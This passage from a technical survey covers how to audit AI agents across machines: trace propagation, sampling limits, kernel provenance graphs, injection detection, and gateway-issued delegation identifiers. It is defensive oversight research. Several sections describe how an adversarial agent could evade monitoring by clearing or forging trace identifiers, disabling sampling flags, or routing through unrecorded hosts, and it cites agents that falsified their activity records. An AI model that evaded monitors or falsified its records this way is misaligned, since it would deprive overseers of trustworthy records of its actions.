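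The company has less influence over D. It can send the header, and under the W3C standard a participating service must pass it on. But the standard also allows a service to restart the trace for privacy reasons, for instance at its boundary with outside services, though services should not do this often. Even if D keeps the identifier, the spans D records stay with D's owner. The company can then quote the identifier when it asks the owner what happened.

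| Operation | Machine | Parent | What the trace shows if the identifier gets lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole task | A | None | The root span, as usual |
| SSH command | A | Whole task | A two-second span with exit status zero and no children |
| Clean-up script | B | SSH command | The start of an unrelated trace, or nothing |
| Job submission | A | Whole task | A short span that ends with a job number |
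| Report job at 02:00 | C | None, but a link to the submission | An unrelated trace with no link, or nothing |
| Delegation | A | Whole task | A span that ends with "completed" |
| Edits to the document | D | Delegation | Spans in D's own traces, if anywhere |

When a program drops the identifier, no error appears, and the trace on A looks like that of a short, successful task. The SSH span may have no children because the command started nothing, because the script creates no spans, or because a report was lost. Fonseca and colleagues warn that people can mistake lost reports for faults.

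An investigator could fall back on matching records by time and command text. Wong and Chen (2026), in *ExecWeave*, tested a cautious version of this on a single machine. Their tool links an agent's command to a process only if exactly one process in a limited time window fits, because a false link could lead an investigator to blame the wrong agent. The tool correctly made no link when several processes fit. But when evidence was missing, the wrong process could appear to be the only one that fit. Some evidence will nearly always be missing when the machines belong to different owners.

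### Why sampling suits debugging and not audit

A trace that crosses every machine intact may still not be saved, because many tracing systems record only a sample. In a test on one of Google's web search clusters, recording every request increased the average response time by 16.3%. Recording one in 16 increased it by 2.1%, and at one in 1,024 Sigelman and colleagues could not measure any slowdown. Google's first production version of Dapper recorded an average of one trace in 1,024. Google's clusters still generated more than a terabyte of trace data a day, so Dapper discarded some recorded traces instead of storing them.

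This works for a busy service because any pattern worth fixing turns up thousands of times. If a system records a fraction *p* of traces and something happens in *n* of them, the chance of recording it at least once is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

With *p* = 1/1,024, the chance of keeping at least one trace of a fault is more than 99.9% if the fault affects 10,000 requests, but about 0.1% if it occurs once. An auditor usually wants to know about one particular run, such as the one in which the script deleted four thousand real customers, and Dapper would almost certainly have discarded the trace of that run. The number of deletions makes no difference, because Dapper keeps or discards each trace as a whole.

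Agents don't need such a low rate. Sigelman and colleagues note that a service with dozens of requests per second can trace every one without too much overhead. A span in Dapper took up 426 bytes on average, so an agent run with a thousand such spans would need less than half a megabyte. Dapper left out the contents of requests for privacy reasons, but an auditor would often want an agent's prompts and tool results, which would add a good deal to the size.

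The company can record everything on A and B, but it can't make C or D do the same. It can set the last field of the header to `01` to show that it is recording, but the W3C standard treats this as a recommendation, partly because callers might abuse it. An adversarial agent that writes its own headers could send `00` instead, and a service that follows the caller's setting might then record nothing. Some systems decide whether to keep a request's record only after they know how long the request took or how it ended. The SSH command was quick and returned zero, so a rule that keeps only slow or failed requests would discard its record.

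### What the specifications for agents provide

Spans are easier to compare if different products use the same names for the same things. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines names for operations such as creating an agent, and gives their status as "Development", so they can still change. Greptime (2026) lists the changes between versions. In version 1.41, OpenTelemetry split the span for invoking an agent into a client form, for an agent that runs elsewhere, and an internal form, for one inside the same program. A monitor could use that distinction to list delegations that leave the machine. The conventions have since moved to their own repository, and TrueFoundry still described them as in development in August 2026. A company that bases audit rules on these names should pin the version it uses.

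Many agents call their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), whose messages don't always travel over HTTP, so the trace identifiers need a place inside the message itself. The July 2026 version of the protocol adds one, which the changelog lists among the minor changes (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A client can put `traceparent` and `tracestate` in a field named `_meta`, in the W3C format, along with `baggage`, which holds other data to send with the request. According to the underlying Model Context Protocol proposal, the reason is compatibility, since some software already used these names and a product that added a prefix to them would have broken the trace. One example is a package documented on pkg.go.dev (2026) that links requests between clients and servers into a single trace.

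The proposal specifies a format for trace context but doesn't require programs to send it, and it provides no way to check that an identifier is genuine. Its security note says only that the field may contain identifiers and that developers should handle them according to their usual data rules.

The identifier can still help with retries. In the July version, a client that loses the connection while waiting for a reply has to resend the request with a new request number. If the first attempt had already deleted something, a shared trace identifier would link the two attempts, but their request numbers would not.

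Protocols for talking to other agents are also moving toward carrying the identifier. In *Meta Field Propagation Conventions*, Cole proposes the same `_meta` field for the Agent Client Protocol, which connects programs such as code editors to agents. A2A requests normally travel over HTTP, so they can carry the ordinary header. D's server can record the identifier while still returning only task states.

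### An auditing engine built on spans

*An End-to-End Agent Auditing Engine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes A2E, a system that uses spans to compare harnesses, the programs that run a model in a loop and give it tools. A2E runs an agent and a benchmark together in a sandbox. Adapters in each harness detect events such as model calls and tool calls. A2E turns each event into a span with a start, an end, a status and a parent, and sends it to a central server. It then scores the run, using fixed rules for measures such as cost and tool success, and a language model for qualities such as reasoning and safety.

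The researchers ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro in nine harnesses on 23 benchmarks. Average correctness ranged from about 0.42 for the worst harness to 0.77 for the best. Planning, tool use and efficiency varied much more, so the spans showed differences that could not have been seen from the final answers alone.

A2E audits agents under controlled conditions, and its adapters are part of the software that runs the agent. In the running example, they would record a successful SSH call. There would be a span for the script only if the company had also set up tracing on B. Without that span, the clean-up would count as a successful tool use.

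### Whom a trace can convince

When the agent is cooperative and the remote machines are honest, a trace greatly improves visibility and attribution. It connects the script on B to one run of the agent on A, even if ten other programs use the same account. If the script also writes the number of deleted rows into its span, the monitor gets a count that A's own records lack. The trace records which operation started which, but it doesn't show whether anyone authorised the deletions or which customer records went into the report's figures.

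Trace data may also arrive too late to stop anything. Half of Dapper's records reached the central store within 15 seconds. Usually 98% arrived within two minutes, but about a quarter of the time the slowest 2% could take hours. Delays like these would often still leave time to cancel the job on C, but they might not leave time to stop a script that does its damage in a minute.

A mistaken agent can lose the trace by accident, for instance by starting a script without passing on the variable. An adversarial agent can also falsify the trace, because the identifier is unsigned and anyone who can read it can copy it. On B, the agent could clear `TRACEPARENT` so that its deletions start a new trace, or replace it with the identifier of another agent's task so that the deletions appear under that task. The W3C standard warns that attackers could forge colliding trace identifiers and make monitoring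 data unusable.

A span can also contain false information. Wong and Chen stress that a span contains what a program reported, and that a reported command does not prove that the process ran. OpenAI's agents falsified their activity record during the Hugging Face attack, and spans built from that record would have repeated the false commands under a valid trace identifier. So whether a trace links an agent to a deletion or omits the deletion, it doesn't prove what the agent did.

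One response is to have a gateway between the agent and the network label requests instead of the agent. The gateway could remove any trace headers the agent supplied, add its own, and record which run each request came from. Fonseca and colleagues already allowed for network devices that add identifiers for clients that can't. The July version of MCP also makes a gateway's work easier, according to a release post (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Each HTTP request must name its operation in the headers, and the server must reject the request if the headers and body disagree. A gateway can therefore log the operation without opening the body, and an agent can't disguise a deletion as a harmless operation when calling a server that enforces this rule. The check doesn't cover trace identifiers.

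The reply works only if the agent can't bypass the gateway, so the company has to block all direct connections from A. The gateway can't add a variable to an encrypted SSH session that passes through it, so it would have to accept the agent's SSH connection and open a second one to B. Each run also needs its own credential. If two agents share one, the gateway can't determine which run sent a request or which identifier to add.

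B must be able to recognise the gateway's labels. It could refuse connections from anywhere but the gateway, or the gateway could sign each label with a key that the agent can't reach. The signature would have to cover the request as well as the identifier. Otherwise, the agent could move a signed label from one request to another.

Even then, the gateway controls the label only as far as B. The script runs on B with the agent's rights and can change the variable before it contacts a third machine, unless B's outgoing traffic also passes through a gateway. The company gets good evidence that a particular run sent a particular request, but it still depends on the records of B, C and D to find out what the request did.

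## Tracking where data and changes came from

A complete trace of the running example would connect the SSH command to the script on B, and the job on C to its submission. It still would not connect the script to the job, because neither sent the other a request. The script changed the customer table in the afternoon, and the job read it at 02:00. To find out why the report's figures are wrong, an investigator has to follow the data through that table.

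Tracking where data and changes came from requires a record of their provenance. *Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture* (Pasquier, Moyer et al., 2017) uses "provenance" to mean the sources of a piece of data and the transformations it went through. Provenance shows which data and processes shaped a result, whereas a trace shows which request started which operation.

### Entities, activities and agents

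Most provenance systems use the vocabulary of PROV, a data model from the World Wide Web Consortium. Pasquier and colleagues apply the three kinds of node in a PROV graph to an operating system. An *entity* is a piece of data, such as a file, a message or a network packet. An *activity* is typically a process that works on entities. An *agent* is a person or organisation on whose behalf an activity runs. The AI agent's process on A is therefore an activity, and the company is the PROV agent behind it.

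Edges show which activity used or generated which entity, and which PROV agent stands behind an activity. From the published report backwards, the graph for the running example is:

1. D's edit generated the document and used the figures.
2. The job on C generated the figures and used the cleaned customer table.
3. The script on B generated the cleaned table. It used the original table and a file of rules for spotting duplicates.
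4. A shell session on B started the script, and the agent's process on A opened that session.

The original and cleaned tables are separate entities, even though they have the same name. CamFlow, the Linux recorder that Pasquier and colleagues built, makes this distinction automatically by creating a new version of an object whenever data flows into it. Otherwise, a program that read a file and wrote back to it would create a loop in which the program and the file depended on each other.

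### How a backward query runs

King and Chen's *Backtracking Intrusions* describes BackTracker, a tool that finds out how an intruder got into a Linux machine. It logs events in which one object affects another, for example when a process starts another process or reads or writes a file. An administrator picks a detection point, such as a file with the wrong contents. BackTracker then builds a graph from that point by reading the log backwards. Whenever an event affected something already in the graph, it adds the source of that event.

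Suppose the customer records are in an ordinary file on B. A query starting from this file would go through the log as follows.

| Time | Event on B | What the query does |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Somebody notices missing customers | Starts with the customer file |
| 11 | An editor saves the rules file | Ignores it, because the rules file isn't in the graph |
| 9 | A web server reads the customer file | Ignores it, because reading doesn't change the file |
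| 8 | The script writes the customer file | Adds the script |
| 5 | The script reads the rules file | Adds the rules file |
| 4 | A shell starts the script | Adds the shell |
| 3 | The SSH server starts the shell | Adds the SSH server's process |
| 2 | The SSH server receives data from A | Adds the connection |
| 1 | An installer writes the rules file | Adds the installer |

Reading backwards excludes the edit at time 11, which came too late to affect the script. For events that last for a while, such as two processes sharing memory, BackTracker also compares the event with the latest time at which a change to the object could still have mattered. In this example, the query finds the installer that supplied the faulty rule, which a trace of the agent's requests would not include.

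King and Chen found that BackTracker increased running time by 9% and produced 1.2 GB of log a day on a demanding workload. Its dependency graphs also need filtering. For instance, the Linux login program reads and writes one shared file at each login, so every session appears to depend on all earlier ones. BackTracker leaves that file out by default.

Wong and Chen note that SPADE, a later system, separated the collection of provenance from its storage and querying. CamFlow, another later system, attaches to the Linux kernel's security hooks, which run whenever a process accesses a file, socket or other kernel object. It increased the time to compile the Linux kernel by 2% and the time taken by a simulated mail server by 11%, and it reduced the rate of one operation in the Redis database by 22%. An administrator can reduce the amount of data by recording only selected objects, but Pasquier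 and colleagues warn that the provenance graph is then no longer guaranteed to be complete.

### Joining the graphs of two hosts

A query on B stops at the connection from A. To continue on A, the investigator must find the other end of that connection. King, Mao and colleagues, in *Enriching intrusion alerts through multi-host causality*, extended BackTracker to log packets as machines send and receive them, and matched them by source address, destination address and sequence number. CamFlow treats each packet as an entity and builds its identifier from similar header fields, including the port numbers. Both machines derive the same identifier, so the packet appears in both graphs and joins them. SSH's encryption doesn't hide these headers. Unlike a trace identifier, this link doesn't require programs to pass anything on.

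King and colleagues tested the method on 12 machines with simulated users downloading and compiling software. An attacker broke into a public web server and then four other machines from there. In 20 minutes the machines produced about 6.6 million events involving 814,262 objects, and more than 2 GB of network traffic. Starting from one suspicious process, the tool traced the attack back to the web server and then forward to all five compromised machines. The final graph had 420 objects and 19 packets, and the analysis took less than 45 seconds. Besides provenance, the tool used alerts about suspicious packets from Snort, a separate intrusion detector, to decide which packets to follow first.

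The match can fail when something between the machines rewrites the headers. Many office routers, for example, replace the sender's address. Pasquier and colleagues suggest comparing contents, times and packet lengths in that case. A gateway that accepts the agent's SSH connection and opens a second one to B also breaks the match, so the company would have to record provenance on the gateway too. Tracking stops at any machine without the recorder, and King and colleagues point out that an attacker can deliberately pass through such a machine to break the chain.

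### Ten thousand possible dependencies

An operating system can observe that a process read some data and later wrote some, but not which input affected which output. To avoid missing a real link, most recorders assume that every output depends on all earlier inputs. A process that reads 200 inputs and then writes 50 outputs therefore has

200 × 50 = 10,000

possible dependencies, even if each output really came from a handful of inputs. This problem is known as dependency explosion. The order of events helps only a little. If the process reads four inputs before each output, the *i*-th output can depend on the first 4*i* inputs, and the total is still 5,100.

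Ma, Zhang and Xu (2016), in *ProTracer*, reduce the number by dividing a process into units. Many long-running programs consist of a loop that handles one request or one click at a time, mostly independently of the others. ProTracer adds markers to the program where each pass through the loop begins and ends, and assumes that an output depends only on inputs from the same unit. With 50 units of four inputs and one output each, the number of dependencies falls to

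50 × (4 × 1) = 200.

ProTracer also logs less. When a unit reads something, ProTracer only labels that unit with the source. It makes a log entry containing the labels when the unit writes to a file or sends data. In tests lasting over three months, it produced about 13 MB of log a day, less than 1.28% of what an earlier unit-based system needed, and slowed servers by less than 7% on average. However, somebody has to prepare each program in advance, which is impractical for scripts that an agent writes as it goes.

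### The agent's context window

An agent's turns, each consisting of a model call and the tool calls that follow it, are not independent. Each prompt normally includes the earlier conversation, so a command in turn 50 can depend on a web page from turn 1. Over 50 turns with four inputs and one command each, this brings the number of possible dependencies from 200 back up to 5,100. Replacing a long conversation with a summary doesn't solve this, because the summary depends on everything it replaced.

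King and colleagues had a smaller version of this problem with email. A mail program reads many messages in one process, so their tool treated every message as affecting everything the program did afterwards. They changed the mail program to report which message the user had open. An agent program has no single open message to report, because the model receives all the messages together.

More detailed tracking inside the model wouldn't help much either. A model computes each word of its output from the whole prompt, so a label on any input would spread to every output. A better test is to remove one input, run the model again and compare the commands. In their survey of work on recording agent runs, Wang and colleagues say that an investigator infers this kind of dependence through replay or similar experiments and cannot read it from a log. Because a model can give different answers to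 the same prompt, the investigator would need several runs with and without each input.

In the running example, this mostly affects how to explain why the agent chose its command. The script on B is ordinary software that read a table and a rules file, so its part of the graph can stay small.

### What finer tracking recovers

Taint tracking attaches a label to data from a chosen source and copies the label wherever the data goes. ProTracer does this for units and files. Other systems follow individual machine instructions and can identify which bytes of an output came from which input.

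Ji, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Enabling Refinable Cross-Host Attack Investigation with Efficient Data Flow Tagging and Tracking*, show the difference between tracking system calls and tracking instructions in an attack through Git. A malicious repository caused a developer's machine to read a private SSH key and the lists of user accounts and groups, then send stolen data to a Git server, which passed it to the attacker. A graph of system calls connects all three files to the theft. Labels that followed the data through individual instructions showed that the key and the account list had reached the attacker but the group list had not.

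According to Ji and colleagues, this kind of cross-machine tracking makes programs 10 to 30 times slower if done while they run. Their system, RTAG, instead records enough of each run to repeat it exactly, then applies the labels later to the relevant processes. It puts identifiers for the labels into network packets, using less than 0.05% of the bandwidth. The company would need the recorder on both A and B before the agent started.

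Even these labels can miss a decision. Ma and colleagues note that many taint trackers have difficulty when data affects a program through a condition instead of a copy. The faulty clean-up script uses such a condition when it deletes one of two people's records if their surnames and postcodes match. It copies nothing from the first record into the second, so a tracker that follows only copies would not connect the deletion to the record that triggered it.

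Labels are most useful for quick checks. CamFlow can attach numeric labels to files and processes, which a program can check before allowing an access. The company could label the customer table and block labelled data from leaving B for any address except C's. It would still need the graph for a full explanation, because a label identifies the source but not the steps in between.

### Markers that outlast the agent's process

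Agent-Warden, the kernel monitor by Cui and colleagues, uses a simple form of labelling for AI agents. It starts by marking the agent's process and then follows four rules:

1. A process started by a marked process gets the marker.
2. A file gets the marker when a marked process writes to it, and keeps it if somebody renames the file.
3. A process gets the marker when it reads a marked file.
4. When a marked process ends, its parent gets the marker.

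Write *m*(*x*) = 1 if object *x* has the marker and 0 otherwise. For an event that links *u* to *v* under one of these rules, the update is

*m*(*v*) ← *m*(*v*) ∨ *m*(*u*),

where ∨ means "or". An object therefore never loses the marker through a later event. Agent-Warden waits until an operation has succeeded before it applies a rule, so a failed write marks nothing.

In the main test, an agent started a script that wrote a temporary file, and another program renamed it. A script that the agent had not started then read the file and wrote to a log. Langfuse, a product that traces agents at the application level, recorded the agent's own steps but not the later read. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain. It can store its markers in two ways, and Cui and colleagues ran the test 30 times with each on two kinds of processor. All 120 runs succeeded. The researchers also observed an independent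 service trying to read a marked file tens of seconds after the agent's main work had ended, and the marker still linked that attempt to the agent. The monitor increased running time by 0.2% to 3.5%.

The researchers designed the task to produce a known chain, so the result shows that the rules work as intended, but not how many unrelated processes would pick up the marker on a busy machine. Rule 4 could cause particular trouble with background work. When a program's parent exits, Linux gives the program a new parent, often systemd, which starts the machine's services. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the marker may then go to systemd. If that happened with the script on B, rule 1 would pass the marker to every service that systemd started afterwards.

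The markers also don't last indefinitely. The version that stores them with the file keeps them in the kernel's in-memory record of the file, its inode, which Linux may discard when memory runs low and always loses on a restart. So a file that the script wrote at 17:10 might have no marker when another program read it at 02:00. Cui and colleagues suggest storing markers on disk but haven't built this. Like the file labels in Bao and colleagues' tool, the markers stay on one machine, so the company would have to install a second copy of Agent-Warden on B and mark the agent's SSH session there as a new starting point.

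### Linking tool calls to processes

Agent-Warden's graph contains processes and files but no prompts or tool calls. ExecWeave, Wong and Chen's tool for matching commands to processes, combines the two kinds of record. By default, it looks for a matching process within three seconds of the command. It labels these links as inferred and grades the evidence for every finding. System calls observed directly get the highest grade, and links based on matching get a low one. A finding that relies on several links gets the grade of the weakest.

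ExecWeave's portable collector checks at intervals which processes are running, so it can miss short ones. Wong and Chen tested it on processes that lasted about 16 milliseconds. It found 18 of 30 when it checked every 20 milliseconds and none of 30 when it checked every 500. Missing processes can cause ExecWeave to match a command with the wrong process.

The collector also added 62.3% to the running time of the longest of three workloads and 408.8% to that of the shortest, which took less than a tenth of a second without it. Wong and Chen ran one real group of agents with a model on the same machine. ExecWeave recorded all four model requests and produced a graph of 60 nodes with three links between agents and processes. This shows that the parts work together, but one run is weak evidence of accuracy. In the controlled matching tests, a simpler rule based on the program's path did just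 as well as the full method.

### Asking the model for its sources

The system records on A still can't show which part of the prompt supplied a command's arguments. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) has the model label every argument itself. It adds instructions to the prompt and extra fields to each tool, where the model must enter the argument's source, such as the user's request or an earlier tool result, and whether it copied, derived or generated the value. Agent-Sentry removes these fields before the tool runs.

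Agent-Sentry uses information about where an agent's data came from to detect injected instructions, which an attacker hides in text that the agent reads. A classifier first compares the pattern of sources with those from earlier runs. If the result is unclear, Agent-Sentry checks sensitive values, such as account numbers, against a list from harmless runs. A second language model judges the remaining cases. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete a calendar event, and injected text tells the agent to email a known colleague. The judge blocks the message because the user never asked for an email and the colleague's address, though legitimate, came from untrusted text.

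In 5,380 recorded runs, Agent-Sentry stopped 96.8% of attacks and let 96.4% of harmless runs through. When Sequeira and colleagues trained it on those runs and tested it on two existing benchmarks, it stopped 90.9% of attacks but let only 64.4% of harmless runs through. Users in those benchmarks often told the agent to take all the details from a file, so the sources looked the same as in an attack. On the main set, the judge alone, with a carefully tuned prompt, stopped 95.4% of attacks and let 98.0% of harmless runs through, so the earlier checks seem to help mainly with speed there. They also reduce reliance on the judge, whose results were much worse with an untuned prompt.

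A model's report of where its data came from is weaker evidence than a kernel's record of a read. Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that these reports are not always reliable and that an attacker may influence them. Agent-Sentry therefore searches the original texts. If the model attributes an account number to the user but the same number appears in an untrusted email, the search finds the number in the email. The search works for exact copies, but it wouldn't show that the agent had taken its rule for duplicates from a web page and reworded it.

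Wang and colleagues distinguish three kinds of recorded link and class such self-reports as the weakest, below links that software recorded during the run and links that somebody inferred later. The model's reasoning in the transcript calls for the same caution, because a model can name a source it did not use or act on one it never mentions. Kernel records and the model's reports are still useful together. Investigators can use a kernel record to rule out a source that the process never received, then use the model's report to choose which of the remaining sources to test first.

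### What provenance can establish about B, C and D

If B has a recorder installed, the company can connect the deletions to the script, the script to an SSH session, and the session to the agent's process on A. It can also find out who supplied the faulty rule. If the records are in a database, the company again needs the database's own log to identify the lost customers, and CamFlow can attach the lines of that log to the graph. Without the log, the graph would be very imprecise. PostgreSQL, for example, serves each connection with its own process, but these processes share memory. CamFlow assumes that data may flow between all processes that share memory, so every connection would appear to affect every table. All of this evidence is reliable only if B's kernel recorded events accurately and nobody has altered the records since.

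**C has only an API log.** If the job reads the customer table directly from B, the database's log on B shows what it requested and when, which establishes that the job read the table after the clean-up. C's log may also show when the job started and finished and where it saved its output. Neither log shows the steps of the calculation, so every figure may depend on everything the job read. But the company wrote the job's code, so it can run the code again on a saved copy of the cleaned table. If the figures match, that is good evidence that they came from the damaged data, though different inputs can occasionally produce the same totals.

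**D has no records**, so the graph contains only the task that the company sent, the document that came back and an activity in between with an unknown number of other inputs. If the figures in the document match C's output, D probably copied them. If they differ, the company can't tell whether D made a mistake, used another source or followed instructions hidden in something it read. The graph does show the most D could have learned from this task, which is whatever the company sent it or allowed it to open. It doesn't show where D sent that data next.

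## Linking each action to the person who authorised it

An investigator can use a provenance graph to trace the wrong figures in the report back to the script on B and its faulty rule. The graph doesn't show who allowed the agent to delete customers. To find that out, the investigator needs the delegation under which the agent started the script.

A delegation, or grant, usually has a scope, such as permission to change one table, and an expiry time. An agent may pass part of its authority to another agent, which is called re-delegation. For example, the agent on A might give D permission to edit the report and nothing else. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of standards for identifying agents, states that re-delegation must narrow the permitted actions. Otherwise D could gain powers that the first person never granted.

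### Authority and causation

Suppose the task in the running example came from two employees. Maya, who looks after customer data, asked the agent to remove duplicate customer records and update the related documents. That same afternoon, Omar, who works in sales, asked the same agent for a report based on clean data.

Knowing what caused an action isn't enough to identify who authorised it. The job on C and the subtask for D may both run under Omar's grant, although neither request caused the other. A single causal chain can also run under two grants. For example, while editing the report, D might look up exchange rates in a database that its own company pays for. The agent on A triggered that lookup, but D's owner authorised it.

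A trace identifier therefore can't double as a record of authority. Grants need a graph of their own, with a link from each grant to the one it came from:

- Maya's grant to the agent on A: remove duplicates and update documents
  - The agent's grant to the script on B: change the customer table
- Omar's grant to the agent on A: produce the report
  - The agent's grant to the job on C: read the customer table
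  - The agent's grant to D: edit the report

Let *R* be the set of pairs (*d*, *e*) in which event *e* ran under grant *d*. Everything done on the strength of a grant *d* is then

Actions(*d*) = { *e* : (*d*′, *e*) ∈ *R*, where *d*′ is *d* or descends from *d* }.

For Omar's grant, this includes D's edits even if D's spans never reach the company. But it requires *R*, which ordinary logs don't contain.

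### Two assignments that fit the same logs

The agent uses one service account for both requests. The machines' logs contain these six events, and the last two columns give two ways to divide them between the grants.

| | Event | First assignment | Second assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e*₁ | The agent starts the clean-up script on B | Maya | Omar |
| *e*₂ | The script deletes customers | Maya | Omar |
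| *e*₃ | The agent submits the job to C | Omar | Omar |
| *e*₄ | The job reads the customer table | Omar | Omar |
| *e*₅ | The agent sends the subtask to D | Omar | Maya |
| *e*₆ | D edits the document | Omar | Maya |

In the first assignment, the agent deleted the customers for Maya. In the second, the agent deleted them to give Omar his clean data, and used Maya's grant only for the document. The log entries are the same in both assignments. If each grant covers at least one event, there are 2⁶ − 2 = 62 possible assignments.

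A June 2026 paper on audit logs for agents proves a general version of this. It assumes that an investigator has a set of events *E*, the causal links *R*<sub>causal</sub> between them, and a function attr that gives each event's attributes, such as the actor, action, resource, outcome and time. There is also a set of delegations *D* and a relation *R*<sub>auth</sub> ⊆ *D* × *E*, the *R* above, which the investigator can't see. The paper writes the act of observing as a function that discards this relation:

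*F*(*E*, *R*<sub>causal</sub>, attr, *D*, *R*<sub>auth</sub>) = (*E*, *R*<sub>causal</sub>, attr).

The relation would be identifiable if two different versions of it always produced different observations. The proof shows that they don't:

1. Take any set of at least two events and two delegations, *d*₁ and *d*₂. Fix the causal links and attributes in any way.
2. Choose two different subsets of the events, *S* and *S*′, each containing at least one event but not all of them.
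3. Let *R*<sub>auth</sub> put the events in *S* under *d*₁ and the rest under *d*₂. Let *R*′<sub>auth</sub> do the same with *S*′.
4. The two relations differ because *S* and *S*′ differ. *F* discards both, so the observations are identical.

In the table, *S* is {*e*₁, *e*₂}, *S*′ is {*e*₅, *e*₆}, and Maya's grant is *d*₁. Better analysis of the same logs wouldn't help, for the same reason that a better monitor on A couldn't distinguish two executions with identical records.

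### Whether attributes really omit the delegation

The proof depends almost entirely on its first step, which fixes the attributes before anyone chooses the delegations. This step is valid only if no attribute depends on the delegation. The researchers state this assumption, but it doesn't hold for every log.

Permissions can rule out some assignments. If Omar's grant allowed no changes on B, *e*₁ and *e*₂ must belong to Maya's, which reduces the 62 assignments to 15. Times can too, since a grant can't cover an action that came before it. Only one assignment would remain if the company had issued a separate credential for each grant, the agent had used the matching one for each action, and every service had logged which one it received. The theorem therefore applies to logs that leave out the delegation and everything that depends on it.

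A session identifier on each event is not enough to link an action to the person who authorised it, because a session is one run of an agent, and the agent could work for both Maya and Omar during that run. A single grant can also extend over many sessions if the agent retries after a crash, starts other agents or schedules a job for 02:00, after its own process has ended.

A `delegation_id` field that the agent fills in itself wouldn't solve the problem either, because the agent could falsify it as easily as a trace identifier.

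### Identifiers issued at a gateway

The researchers propose that a gateway issue the identifiers. Their design, a common information model (CIM) for agent events, works as follows:

1. The gateway authenticates the person or service behind a grant and creates a delegation identifier bound to that principal.
2. It attaches the identifier to every tool call made under the grant. When an agent passes authority on, the new grant gets its own identifier and a link to its parent.
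3. It translates each tool's operations into a small shared vocabulary. `get`, `download` and `readFile` all become "read", while adding a member or creating a public link becomes "share". The translation uses the names of operations, so the gateway needn't read the contents.
4. If a call arrives with no delegation, the gateway records it as "unknown" instead of guessing.

An investigator can then ask for everything done under Omar's grant and any grants derived from it, or for every "share" that sent data outside the company. Answering these questions took 1 to 3 steps with the identifiers, compared with 6 to 14 steps of joining and matching logs without them.

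The parent links and the bound principal also help investigators detect a leak that someone has spread over many grants. A person might issue ten grants that each allow an agent to read one sensitive document, and an eleventh that allows an agent to share the results. No single grant looks alarming, but an investigator can examine all eleven together because they trace back to the same person.

The gateway still has to match each call to its grant. A separate credential for each run isn't enough if one run serves both Maya and Omar, because only the agent can match each call to a request. The company would need a separate run for each grant.

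The gateway on A would also record only three of the six events: the calls that start the script, submit the job and send the subtask. It would record the first as "invoke", so "delete" would not appear in its log. The researchers suggest that services under the company's control produce the same kind of record, which would work for the database on B. For C and D, the request has to include information about the grant.

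### What the experiment measured

The simulation covered 10,000 users and 100,000 agents carrying out three kinds of workflow, with 3,000 runs of each. In the first, an agent reads from several tools in parallel and writes up the result. In the second, agents start other agents and re-delegate to them. The third has many retries. Depending on the tool, 60% to 80% of events carried a trace identifier.

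The study compared CIM with three methods that group events by delegation without a delegation identifier. The trace method groups events that share a trace and falls back on sessions. The time-window method groups events that occur close together, using the best of three window lengths between five seconds and two minutes. The hybrid method starts with groups based on traces and sessions, then merges these groups by time, user, agent and tool, much as a security team might do today.

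*Ambiguity* is the number of groupings that fit the records, so one is the best score. *Recall* is the share of a delegation's events that a method finds. If *E*\*(*d*) is the true set of events for *d* and *Ê*(*d*) is the method's group,

recall(*d*) = |*E*\*(*d*) ∩ *Ê*(*d*)| / |*E*\*(*d*)|.

| Workflow | Method | Median ambiguity | Median recall | Recall at 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
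| Parallel reads | Trace | 1 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| | Time window | 169 | 1 | 0.79 |
| | Hybrid | 1,543 | 1 | 1 |
| Re-delegation | Trace | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| | Time window | 10,856 | 1 | 1 |
| | Hybrid | 107,718 | 1 | 1 |
| Retries | Trace | 1 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| | Time window | 130 | 1 | 0.68 |
| | Hybrid | 1,107 | 1 | 1 |

These figures come from the paper's results table, which the paper's text contradicts in two places. The table lists the ambiguity of 10,856 and the recall of 0.79 under the time window, but the text attributes the ambiguity to the trace method and the recall to the hybrid.

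The trace method did badly on two workflows because the median delegation there was split over 35 or 55 unconnected traces. This is good evidence, at least in simulation, that actions authorised by the same delegation often don't belong to the same causal chain. In the re-delegation workflow, the method found nearly every event for the median delegation, but only because each simulated delegation happened to produce one connected trace. Its median ambiguity was one in every workflow, so a method can be unambiguous and still miss 94% of the events.

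The hybrid's perfect recall doesn't by itself show that it groups events correctly, because a method that put every event in the company into one group would also score one. Precision, the share of events in a group that belong there, would reveal such errors, but the main results don't include it. The hybrid's high ambiguity suggests that it often merges separate delegations, but these numbers don't show how often an investigator using it would blame the wrong person.

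CIM scores one on both measures by construction, because the gateway records the delegation of every call it handles and the researchers took the correct answers from the same gateway. The score applies only to covered events, and the simulated gateway covered 80% of calls. The researchers acknowledge both points and present the experiment as a test of how badly the other methods do.

The researchers measured the overhead in a small deployment with real tool calls, which produced about 70,000 events. The extra fields increased the size of an event from 341 to 588 bytes. The gateway added a delay of 0.01 milliseconds at the median and 0.29 milliseconds at the 95th percentile. The researchers expect more overhead at production scale, but the delay could grow a lot before anyone would notice it next to a call to a language model.

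### Writing the chain into a credential

For D's edits, the credential can contain the information about the grant. OAuth is a widely used standard that lets an application act for a user without the user's password. The application receives an access token, a piece of data it sends to a service with each request. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, 2020) adds a way to trade one token for another that suits the next service. It distinguishes *impersonation*, where the new token names only Omar and the service can't tell the agent from him, from *delegation*, where the new token names both Omar and the agent acting for him.

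In the running example, the exchange could go as follows:

1. The agent on A sends the company's authorisation server two tokens. The `subject_token` represents Omar and the `actor_token` represents the agent.
2. The server checks both. Omar's token may contain a `may_act` field that names the agents allowed to act for him.
3. The server issues a token about Omar with the agent on A as the actor, and the agent passes it to D.
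4. D exchanges that token, together with its own, for one that the company's document service accepts.

The contents of the last token might be:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://auth.company.example",
  "aud": "https://docs.company.example",
  "sub": "omar@company.example",
  "scope": "report.edit",
  "exp": 1796493600,
  "act": {
    "iss": "https://auth.partner.example",
    "sub": "agent-d",
    "act": {
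      "iss": "https://auth.company.example",
      "sub": "agent-a"
    }
  }
}
```

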